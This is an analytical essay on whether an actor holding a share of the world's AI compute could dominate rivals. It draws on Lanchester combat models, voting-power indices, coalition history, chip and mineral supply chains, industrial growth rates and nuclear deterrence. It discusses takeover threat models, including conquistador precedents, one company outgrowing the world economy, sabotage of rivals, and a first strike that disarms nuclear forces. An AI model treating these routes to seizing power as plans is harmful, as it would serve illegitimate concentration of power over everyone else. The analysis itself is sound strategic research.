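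To stay ahead, the attacker would have to keep its rivals from rebuilding or outgrow them in the meantime. A successful attack could provide the head start that Kokotajlo's small nation gets from its lead in AI. But losing their AI chips wouldn't stop the rivals' economies, because the rivals would keep their workers, factories and armies.

A second attack would probably be harder than the first. The flaws used in the first would be known, and owners could disconnect their most important machines from outside networks. They would lose customers, but the chips could still do research or search for flaws. Disconnecting the machines would also deny the attacker the access that AISI's models had from the start. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, and Iran kept enriching uranium. Garfinkel and Dafoe model only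 one round of conflict. They suspect that further rounds wouldn't change the basic pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.

An attack would also give the victims a reason to pool their compute. If they did, the attacker would face all of them at once. It might avoid this for a while by hiding its identity. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail, because a potential aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might be caught. But secrecy would be hard to maintain if one actor's machines were the only ones still running. Nuclear-armed victims could also retaliate by other means, or threaten sabotage before the attack came. An attacker that did stop every other AI programme would still have to keep them stopped, and Amadori and colleagues think it's unclear whether such a state could even remain stable internally.

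Everyone else could use the same low-compute attacks. If attacking takes a third as much compute as defending, an actor with 25% of the world's compute can overwhelm rivals with 75%, but a rival with just over 8% can overwhelm that actor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used more than 8% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If attacking takes half as much compute as defending, an actor with a third of the world's compute can beat everyone else, but a rival with a sixth can beat that actor. In both cases, whoever strikes first has the advantage, because an actor whose machines are down can't strike back.

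Fear of being second could make every side more willing to attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. It finds that war is likely when attackers have a large advantage, though such wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. When attackers have that advantage, a small rival has an easier job than the actor seeking dominance. It only has to do enough damage to stop its opponent from pulling ahead, and it can do so again if the opponent rebuilds. It doesn't have to govern anyone or keep its opponents down for years. The fewer resources an attack takes, the less compute an actor needs to overwhelm everyone else, and the less its rivals need to stop it.

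## When rivals do not act together

An actor with a quarter of the world's compute might dominate all its rivals if 15 owners held the rest in equal shares, because it would have five times as much compute as any one of them. This would require that the rivals didn't combine and that the actor could take them on separately. The majority argument instead treats all the rivals as one opponent, which in this case would have three times the actor's compute.

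### Beating rivals one at a time

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that a force therefore has only 1/N of its full strength if it fights in N equal parts, one after another. In the paper's example, the larger army has twice as many units, but the smaller army's units are three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, the larger army wins. If the smaller army can fight the two halves of the larger army one at a time, it wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

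The same rule shows how divided an actor's rivals must be. Suppose each side's units are equally good and in proportion to its compute. An actor with a share s faces n equal rivals, each with a share of (1 − s)/n. Each fight takes the square of one rival's share away from the square of the actor's own, so after n fights the actor's remaining strength is

s² − (1 − s)²/n

This is above zero when

n > ((1 − s)/s)²

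To win, a holder of a quarter of the compute therefore needs more than nine equal rivals, and a holder of a third needs more than four. Against 12 equal rivals, the holder of a quarter would win every fight and finish with half its force. If the 12 paired up, it would face six opponents and lose.

The table shows how the number changes under other assumptions, including the compromise power of 1.5. In each case, the actor wins if it faces more equal rivals than the number listed.

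| Share of compute | Square law | Power of 1.5 instead of 2 | Square law, winner takes over the loser's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| A quarter | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| A fifth | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| A tenth | 81 | 729 | 9 |

In the last column, the winner captures the loser's chips intact and turns them into units of its own before the next fight. The actor then only has to be larger than each rival it meets, because every victory leaves it stronger. Data centre owners would presumably try to disable their chips before losing them, so the true figure may lie between the first and last columns. More effective units also reduce the share of compute the actor needs. If its units are three times as effective as its rivals', a quarter of the world's AI compute is enough against more than three rivals, even without captured chips.

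Real rivals differ in size, and under the square law the actor wins if the square of its share is larger than the sum of the squares of its rivals' shares. The actor therefore cannot win if any one rival is as large as it is, however divided the others are.

Google owned a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the square of that share is 0.0625. The other four hyperscalers together owned about 46%. If each had 11.5%, the squares of their shares would add up to 0.053, and everyone else's would need to add only about 0.01 for the rivals' total to match Google's. The four hyperscalers' total would be higher if their shares were unequal. Although no one expects these companies to fight, the example shows that a few medium-sized rivals can be a much bigger obstacle than a hundred small ones.

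The one-at-a-time result also relies on the square law, which fits real battles poorly. Under the linear law, dividing the rivals makes no difference, because the actor loses as many units against 12 small opponents as against one opponent of the same total size. MacKay cites an analysis of many battles whose exponents imply a power of about 0.7. With a power below 1, splitting up would make the rivals stronger. He also notes that if both armies split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the outcome is the same as in a single battle. So the actor gains nothing from its rivals' division unless it can concentrate on one rival while the others wait.

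Smaller armies have sometimes defeated larger forces that were divided. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) describes Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796, in which he had 38,000 troops against 52,000 from Piedmont and Austria. Under the square law, 38,000 troops can beat two forces of 26,000 in turn. Piedmont signed a separate armistice within weeks, leaving the Austrians to fight alone. In North Africa, British forces defeated an Italian army four times as large and took 130,000 prisoners, because the Italian positions were too far apart to support one another.

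The Italians had a single commander, so their problem was distance rather than disunity. Distance would matter much less to companies defending data centres, which could send each other a software fix or lend each other computing power within minutes. They would, however, have to notice the first attack and be willing to help. An actor could stay hidden for longer if it attacked everyone at once, but it would then lose the advantage of fighting its rivals separately.

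### Bargaining power below one half

Disunity among rivals also helps a large minority holder when the contest is a negotiation. In *Values of Large Games II* (1978), John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley studied votes in which a few large holders face an "ocean" of tiny ones that do not act together. Suppose the holders join a coalition one by one in random order. A holder's power is its chance of being the one that brings the coalition up to half of all the votes.

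For a single large holder with a share w below one half, that chance is

w/(1 − w)

A holder with a quarter of the votes is decisive if the small holders who joined before it have between 25% and 50%. The small holders have 75% in total, so this happens a third of the time. A holder with a third of the votes is decisive half of the time.

The result changes if there is a second large holder. *Oceanic Games* (Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2019) applies the theory to blockchains, which are shared ledgers, such as Bitcoin's, that anyone with half of the computing power can control. The table gives the power of a miner with 40% of the computing power. Small miners hold whatever the two large ones don't.

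| Second miner's share | Power of the miner with 40% |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 9% | 65% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 40% | 25% |

In the last case, the small miners together have only 20% of the computing power but half of the bargaining power, because either large miner needs them to reach a majority.

A score of one half means that if a majority coalition forms and its members divide a prize, a holder of a third can expect about half of it. The holder doesn't control half of what happens, because it still needs partners with another sixth of the total, and the other two thirds could form a majority without it. Leonardos and colleagues add that the scores leave out ethical commitments and practical constraints, so nobody should rely on them alone.

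The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, gives large holders far more power than the Shapley–Shubik index, the measure of bargaining power just described. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2001) compared the two using the shareholders of 444 large British companies. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each shareholder tossed a coin, so thousands of small votes nearly cancel out and a single large block usually decides the result.

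At the insurer Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22% and the next largest had 3.5%. The largest had 28% of the power on the first index and at least 98% on the second. At the retailer Liberty, the two largest shareholders each had just under 23%, and they had similar power on both indices.

Leech found that the Banzhaf index better fits what is known about real companies. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large American corporations in the 1920s, put the threshold for working control at about 20% of the votes when the other shareholders were scattered. The London Stock Exchange's rules treated 30% as a controlling holding.

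The holder of a quarter of the world's compute could come close to control if the other owners behaved like the small shareholders in Leech's calculation, who vote at random. But the other owners might deliberately oppose a holder that tried to dominate them. Shareholders also usually all want the company to make money, and they have agreed that whoever wins the vote decides. No such agreement gives the holders of half of the world's AI compute authority over everyone else.

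In competition law, a company can be dominant with less than half of a market. The EU's courts presume that a company with a 50% share is dominant unless there are exceptional circumstances. Below that, the size of its rivals matters. In 1999 the European Commission found British Airways dominant in the British market for travel agents' services with only 39.7% of the ticket sales, because its competitors were much smaller. The EU's courts upheld the decision. The Commission's 2009 guidance says that dominance is unlikely below 40%, but allows for exceptions when competitors can't restrain the leading company, for example because their capacity is seriously limited. A shortage of chips could be such a limit.

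In this legal sense, a dominant company can act largely without worrying about how its competitors and customers will respond. This is much less power than Bostrom's world domination. British Airways could pressure travel agents, but Virgin Atlantic, which had complained about it, kept flying. Competition law also restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that wanted to pool their compute against a leader might need a government's permission.

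### Whether the weak unite against the strong

Many scholars of international relations expect states to form alliances against whichever state threatens to become dominant. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known advocate of this theory, argued that weaker states, if they are free to choose, tend to join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. If he was right, the majority argument's assumption of a united opposition would be reasonable, because a bid for dominance would create a united opposition even if none exists today.

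History is much less reassuring. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) examined eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and concluded that they were inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. One state often ended up dominating the rest.

Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2004) offers an explanation for why rivals fail to act together. Leaders may disagree about how serious a threat is, and a weak or unpopular government may not be able to persuade its people to pay for resisting it. Britain and France responded too slowly to Germany in the 1930s partly for these reasons. States are also tempted to wait, since each benefits if others stop the threat at their own expense.

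Qin, in ancient China, is the clearest example of a state that beat its neighbours separately. Coalitions drove it back more than once during the third century BC, but they didn't last. Qin offered separate deals, bribed officials and made friends with distant states while attacking nearer ones. Between 230 and 221 BC, it conquered the six other major states one after another. Qi, the farthest away, stood aside while the other five fell, and then surrendered. Qin was already the strongest single state and gained land and people with each conquest, so its final campaigns are closer to the last column of the table of rivals than to the first.

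A large alliance eventually defeated Napoleon, in 1813 and 1814 and again in 1815, but only after about 20 years in which several coalitions failed and some of his enemies became his allies for a time. Rivals who took that long to unite against a leader in AI would probably be too late.

Forces much smaller than their opponents have won by recruiting allies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo thinks all three had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better.

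By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards were roughly 1% of the attacking force, but they later broke their treaties with the allies and ruled the whole region.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used these cases to challenge the idea that taking over the world requires more strength than everyone else combined. He described conquest as a diplomatic process in which an actor can start small and gain allies for the next battle with each victory. This resembles the idea that a minority holder could win by dealing with its rivals one at a time, except that in conquest the rivals supply most of the strength.

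Critics of the 2020 essay pointed to disease. Smallpox killed many Aztecs and threw the region into chaos, and the Inca empire was suffering a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of disruption, but changed his mind after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's conquests support him, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in them. But Albuquerque also relied on local allies, and he wanted ports rather than whole empires.

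A reply to the talk raises a different problem, which is that the peoples of Mexico were separate groups rather than one badly organised group. Many were hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest local power. Those who joined Cortés did what balancing theory predicts, but against the Aztecs. They had little reason to think that a few hundred foreigners were the greater danger.

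The conquistadors are therefore weak evidence that a tiny minority can overpower a majority, but better evidence that rivals may misjudge whom to unite against. An AI company or state with a modest share of the world's compute could benefit from the same mistake if others saw it as useful help against a larger power. It would then lead a coalition with far more compute than its own. To dominate its partners too, it would have to turn on them before they could unite. Kokotajlo says he is not an expert on this history, and his examples are all successful expeditions. He says perhaps six to 12 others wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes.

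### Pooling compute in 2026

Several proposals would bring today's smaller holders together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) suggest that "bridge powers", their term for countries outside the United States and China, should build frontier models jointly. These countries could share the large fixed cost of training a model, while each covered its own cost of running it, which grows with the number of users. The proposal also relies on talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the two leaders.

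The compute available for such a partnership is small. The blueprint lists 1,079,000 H100e in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. These add up to about a tenth of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the count evidently leaves out most machines, but the proportions are still informative. By this count, the United States has nearly 14 times as much compute as the other G7 countries combined, and about three and a half times as much as those countries and China together.

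Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership to produce models at or near the frontier, by using novel approaches and concentrating on a few goals, so that its members don't depend on foreign systems. They don't claim that it could match the American total of compute. A leader could find it harder to cut off countries that had a good model of their own, but the partnership would not create the united opposition that the majority argument assumes.

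A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, would include the United States in a coalition of democracies. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the members should combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to stay ahead of authoritarian states. They recommend faster approval for allied investments, a common industrial policy for critical minerals and joint research on safety. Each company would keep its own chips, so the coalition would not be a single actor holding the combined share of compute. The coalition would also include the strongest holder of compute rather than oppose it.

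Coalitions of this kind can be slow. In the blueprint, the European Union's five planned "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, were expected by 2027. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun, more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. A single company can therefore install roughly as many chips as a gigafactory would hold while a group of governments is still preparing a call for proposals.

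Smaller countries may prefer to align with one of the leaders. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) predicts that if the United States and China restrict their best models to trusted partners, other countries will have to choose a patron and make themselves useful to it. If the two leaders instead compete to sell AI widely, these countries could play them off against each other. Similarly, in the blockchain case with two large miners, small miners gain influence because both large miners want them. Small miners can also gain by joining a leader. When one miner has 40% of computing power and the next has 9%, each unit scores 2.6 times as high in the large miner's hands as in a small one's.

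However, the two leaders are far from equal in compute. Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, but his figures give the United States five times as much computing performance as China. He also thinks smaller powers may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself quickly. China and the United States are each other's main rivals but still negotiate, so they could unite against a third party. But if everyone else united against the United States, they would hold only about a quarter of the world's compute. An actor that controlled all the American compute would already have a majority, so it would not matter whether its rivals united.

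Disunity among rivals matters much more for a single company. The other four hyperscalers together own nearly twice as much compute as Google, so they could form a larger bloc without help from abroad. An agreement among four American companies, possibly under pressure from their government, would be far easier to arrange than one among dozens of states. But the four compete with one another, and two of them, Microsoft and Amazon, sell computing power to rival AI laboratories.

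## Compute without factories and chip supply

An actor with most of the world's AI chips could produce more designs, software and plans than everyone else combined. To turn a design into drones, power stations or new chips, it would also need machines, electricity and raw materials, and others may own most of those. A majority of compute may therefore not be enough for dominance.

How far short compute alone falls depends on whether compute and factories are complementary inputs, meaning that more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. AI can save on physical inputs by designing lighter parts or running a factory with fewer stoppages, but it cannot make steel without a steelworks.

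### How a majority can lose

Suppose bloc A has 60 of the world's 100 units of compute and 20 of its 100 units of factories. Bloc B has 25 units of compute and 45 of factories, and other countries hold the rest. The table shows four ways to calculate a bloc's output as an average of its compute, c, and its factories, f. It also gives the elasticity of substitution for each, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for researchers and experiments.

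| How compute and factories combine | Elasticity | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fully replaces the other: (c + f)/2 | infinite | 40 | 35 |
| Geometric mean: √(cf) | 1 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| Harmonic mean: 2cf/(c + f) | 0.5 | 30 | 32.1 |
| Neither replaces the other: the smaller of c and f | 0 | 20 | 25 |

Bloc A leads if compute replaces factories easily enough, with an elasticity of substitution above about 0.77. Below that, bloc B leads. Nobody can measure this elasticity for AI that doesn't exist yet.

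With the harmonic mean, more chips hardly help A. Ten more units of compute would raise its output from 30 to 31.1, while ten more units of factories would raise it to 40. Even if A held all 75 units of compute outside B, its output would be 31.6, still below B's 32.1.

A software lead would do slightly better. If A got 1.4 times as much out of each chip as B, its 60 units would count as 84 and its output would be 32.3, just ahead. But no software lead could raise A's output above 40, because its factories would limit production.

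The example gives compute and factories equal weight, but compute would matter more in research or cyberattacks, and factories more in a long war.

### Electricity, minerals and machines

The United States and China resemble the two blocs, although the real gap in compute is wider. The table's electricity comparison comes from *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The other figures come from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the two sides' supply chains by the research firm Rhodium Group.

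| Input | United States or its partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, April 2025 | 75% (United States) | 15% |
| Electricity generated | Half of China's total (United States) | Twice the American total |
| Data centres the power supply could run by 2030, with American chips | Under 140 gigawatts (United States) | 280 gigawatts |
| Older types of chip, 2025 | 60% made outside China | 40% |
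| Refining of 20 strategic materials | Largest refiner of one at most | Largest refiner of 19 |

If output depends on the geometric mean of compute and physical inputs, China would need five times America's physical inputs to offset its fivefold disadvantage in compute. It has only twice America's electricity, so by that measure of physical inputs the United States would still be ahead by about 1.6 to 1.

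Electricity figures probably understate China's industrial advantage. In 2024, Chinese manufacturers accounted for more than half of the world's demand for copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and the rare earths used in magnets. Older chips matter too, because they control motors, sensors and power supplies. A single humanoid robot might contain about 1,000 of these chips.

The United States and China are short of different inputs for data centres. American developers wait for permits, grid connections and generating equipment. China has spare power, since most of its coal plants run less than half of the time, but it lacks advanced chips. Chinese AI hardware also needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same work, so the 280 gigawatts would do only as much as about 110 gigawatts with Nvidia's hardware. Rhodium Group still expects China to have enough power to match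 total American compute in 2030, if it can make the chips.

### Where new chips come from

Holding a majority of installed compute also depends on a steady supply of new chips, and no country makes advanced chips by itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. Japan produces about 90% of two essential chemical materials. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of that market, and the American company Micron has the rest.

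TSMC has committed $165 billion to building factories in Arizona, but CFR expects the United States to have only about 28% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032. The US lead over China in compute therefore depends on companies in several allied countries. TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips as Huawei and SMIC, China's leading AI chipmakers, have for theirs.

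Suppose an actor owned 60% of the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, or about 12 million H100e, and then lost access to new chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that manufacturers were selling about 4 million H100e a quarter. If other buyers took all of that, the actor's share would fall to half after three months and to a third after a year, even if none of its chips broke. Sales have been growing, so the real decline would probably be faster. If a war over Taiwan stopped production for everyone, the actor would keep its 60% until its chips wore out.

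China controls many of the materials that AI hardware suppliers need. It produces about 79% of the world's germanium, an ingredient in the optical fibre that connects AI chips, and it restricted germanium exports in 2023 in response to American chip controls. In October 2025 it announced that companies anywhere in the world would need a licence to trade magnets containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. It then delayed the rule for a year as part of a truce with the United States. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open, so China's customers can't replace its supply quickly.

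The United States can apply pressure in the same way. Congress has considered a bill that would force Dutch and Japanese companies to stop servicing advanced machines in Chinese chip factories. Without servicing and spare parts, the machines would degrade and eventually fail.

A leading AI company would also have to bargain with its suppliers. In a discussion below the Forethought essay, Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the company in second place. If the leader used its AI to help ASML build a better machine, it's unclear which of the two would keep the profits. Davidson thinks working with ASML would be much faster than trying to replace it.

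Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligent AI could probably find a way around ASML. It might steal ASML's data, buy the company, hire its staff or offer its suppliers more money. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML keeps important data on machines with no internet connection and much of its knowledge is in its employees' heads. Buying from the suppliers would also take many months, because ASML built its factories from years of their output.

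He conceded that ASML would lose most of its bargaining power if the leader could stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, because ASML would have no other customer to wait for. An AI monopoly would give the leader more leverage over suppliers than a majority of chips would, because suppliers can still have several strong customers when the leader has only a majority.

### The price of going alone

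Davidson suggests that a leader might accept a temporary loss of output to become self-sufficient. He imagines the United States producing more than half of world output and then ending trade with everyone else. Output might fall to a third of its previous level on both sides, but the American share would stay above half. The United States might also threaten to end trade and negotiate a deal that avoided the loss. He thinks it especially plausible that the country would reduce trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell.

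How long the leader takes to recover depends on how fast the economy grows. If its output has fallen to a third, it needs about 1.6 doublings to recover, which takes 19 months if output doubles every year but only seven weeks if it doubles every month. Davidson suggests that a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for economic dominance.

The assumption that both sides lose equally matters even more. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else fell to half, each side would be left with 20% of the original world output. A country that has most of the AI chips but not the companies that make them would have reason to expect the larger loss.

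Ownership of the factories also affects who gains from trade. If several American AI companies compete to sell their services, factory owners in other countries may keep most of the profit. A single AI company could charge much more. Foreign governments could tax factories on their land, even if American companies owned them. Kokotajlo compares American-owned factories abroad with the mines, plantations and railways that European colonisers built on other people's land, which didn't make the local people powerful. The comparison holds only if the AI leader also has enough military power to protect its property abroad.

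### One company against $400 trillion

Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he called unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain one by automating its research before anyone else, then keep it by buying up AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control almost all of the world's useful cognitive work.

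The company would still need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as buildings, machines and vehicles. Davidson puts the rest of the world's stock at about $400 trillion, or four times the yearly output of the world economy. The company couldn't buy enough to overtake that, even spending $1 trillion a year, so it would have to build machines that built more machines.

Davidson gives the company $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months to expand it before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubled every month, the company would finish with

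$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

That would be enough, but Davidson thought monthly doubling was unlikely just after AI reaches human level. He expected about one doubling a year. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if everyone else's stock stayed the same.

He later decided that he had counted the company's head start in building factories from too early a point. It should begin at the end of the software feedback loop, when the company's AI would be far better than human level and the company would have had longer to experiment with robots. The rest of the world would then catch up in AI. If it still had more physical capital when it did, it would produce more machines than the company, learn more from producing them and grow faster.

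Davidson also thought that $1 trillion and nine months were too generous. In his revised view, the most plausible cases start with about $250 billion of physical capital, a lead of about six months and a doubling time of about one month, which then gets shorter. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would become only $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the rest of the world's capital.

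So the result depends on how quickly growth accelerates. A reader of the essay suggested that the doubling time might halve after every three doublings. Under that assumption, a company that started with $250 billion and a one-month doubling time would pass $400 trillion in about four months. Davidson notes that the rest of the world wouldn't use all its capital for growth, so the company might not have to match the full $400 trillion. He finds the scenario more plausible than he did at first but would still bet against it.

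### How fast robots could build factories

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar estimate by a different method. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI could do any work a person can, including operating robots, and calculated how fast such an economy could reproduce itself. Even with 2017 production methods, output would double about every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

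People now consume about four fifths of American output, but an automated economy could reinvest far more. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

In the calculation, chips and robots would make up only a small part of the automated economy's output, and a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow its growth. If that is right, a bloc that already had enough chips to run its machines would gain little industrial output from owning more.

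Bloc A in the earlier example has 20 units of factories against B's 45. At one doubling a year, it would need a 14-month head start to match B. But that rate applies only to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because the machines needed to build robots are scarce too. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. On that schedule, the United States would need four years to reach China's present electricity output, even if China's output did not grow.

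Shortages of raw materials would slow this growth but probably not stop it. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, and Binder expects oil to be the only resource that would truly run short. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. He also thinks a few jobs that still need people wouldn't slow growth much at first. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

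Binder's calculation gives a maximum growth rate for an economy that puts almost everything into growth. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows rapid industrial growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Kokotajlo expects growth to be faster, because superintelligent AI wouldn't be limited to the methods of 2017. He also sees a chance of more than 5%, but less than half, that it would be faster still. In that scenario, the AI would work out the theory of microscopic machines, run only the necessary experiments in thousands of laboratories and build the machines, all within three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. If this happened, a shortage of ordinary factories would hardly matter.

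The country with the best AI may not build factories fastest. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI but still win industrial dominance. They describe three stages of industrial growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturers build things with atomic precision. A large existing industry would help most in the first stage, when AI still needs human workers and ordinary factories. That would favour China if its AI were good enough to direct the workers.

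### The case that compute comes first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on American and Chinese AI, treats compute as the most important input. The company argues that talent, data and better algorithms matter, but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It expects a lead in chips to become a lead in algorithms, and to grow as AI does more of the research.

The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate gives the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if Washington tightens its controls on chips. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls, together with measures against the copying of American models, could give the United States and its allies a 12-to-24-month lead in AI. It expects that lead to extend to other technologies by speeding up research on chips, biotechnology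 and advanced materials. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that these controls would restrict.

This argument doesn't refute the case for factories, because Anthropic's claim that other inputs are irrelevant without compute is only about developing better AI. Anthropic also writes that "intelligence alone is not sufficient". China could make up for having slightly weaker AI by adopting it faster throughout its economy and security services and selling cheap AI around the world. Anthropic describes the competition as a contest with no finish line, and leading such a contest is a more modest aim than the world domination in Bostrom's definition.

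A long enough lead in AI could make up for a shortage of factories. In an automated economy that doubled every year, a 12-month head start would double production and a 24-month head start would quadruple it. Either could offset China's current twofold advantage in electricity, but only if American industry were already automated when the head start began. If the United States still had to build the robots and power stations, a 24-month lead would end about two years before its electricity generation first doubled.

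## Armed forces and nuclear deterrence

Russia and North Korea own hardly any AI chips. An actor with most of the world's compute, and enough factories to use it, might still be unable to make either country submit, because both have nuclear weapons.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they think AI won't let countries completely dominate rivals who keep a second strike. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output, but the United States still can't dictate to Russia or North Korea on the matters they care about most.

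Goldstein and Salib (2025) similarly argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't rule the world unless AGI also breaks nuclear deterrence. AGI here means AI that matches people at all cognitive work.

Deterrence protects a country's vital interests much better than its lesser ones. Winter-Levy says that in disputes between nuclear powers, willingness to run risks matters more than strength. A threat of nuclear war is believable when a country's territory or government is at stake, and much less so in a dispute about trade. A leader in AI could outgrow Russia, take over its export markets and claim resources in space without giving it a good reason to start a nuclear war. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the others would need one of them to protect them. Nuclear weapons are therefore a serious obstacle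 to world domination in Bostrom's sense, but a much weaker one to the economic dominance Davidson describes.

### When only the United States had the bomb

From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Writers often add that it had about half of the world's manufacturing, which is roughly right for the end of the war. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, puts the American share at more than half in 1945. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated it at about 45% in 1953, when Europe and Japan had recovered. Kennedy puts the American share of the world's total output at about a third.

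The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union during the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviets rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. In August 1949 they tested their own atomic bomb.

One reason was that the United States had few bombs. According to declassified US figures, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that none of the 50 was assembled, and that assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. Planners also had poor maps of the Soviet Union and were unsure how many of those bombers would reach their targets.

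In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40% if all 133 bombs in the war plan at the time hit their targets. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had about 2.9 million troops in 1948, according to figures Nikita Khrushchev later published, while the United States had cut its forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million. The United States could therefore have lost its European allies if it had launched an atomic attack.

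Winter-Levy says American leaders also didn't think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Some people did want to use the advantage while it lasted. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union.

These years are an imperfect guide to what an AI leader could do, partly because the United States never tried to conquer the Soviet Union. A less scrupulous government might have achieved more with the same bombs. But in one respect an AI leader today would have a harder task than the United States had, because Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the Soviet Union then had none.

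In other respects, an actor leading in AI could have an easier task than the United States had during its atomic monopoly. An atomic bomb doesn't help anyone build the next one, but AI might help design better weapons and produce them faster. The American stockpile became large only as the monopoly ended, growing from 50 bombs in mid-1948 to about 300 in 1950. An actor whose AI could design weapons and run the factories might achieve similar growth in months. However, the United States had all of the world's atomic bombs, while an actor with 60% of the world's compute would face rivals who had the other 40% and AI of their own.

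### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) was an early argument that a lead in AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. He thinks a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

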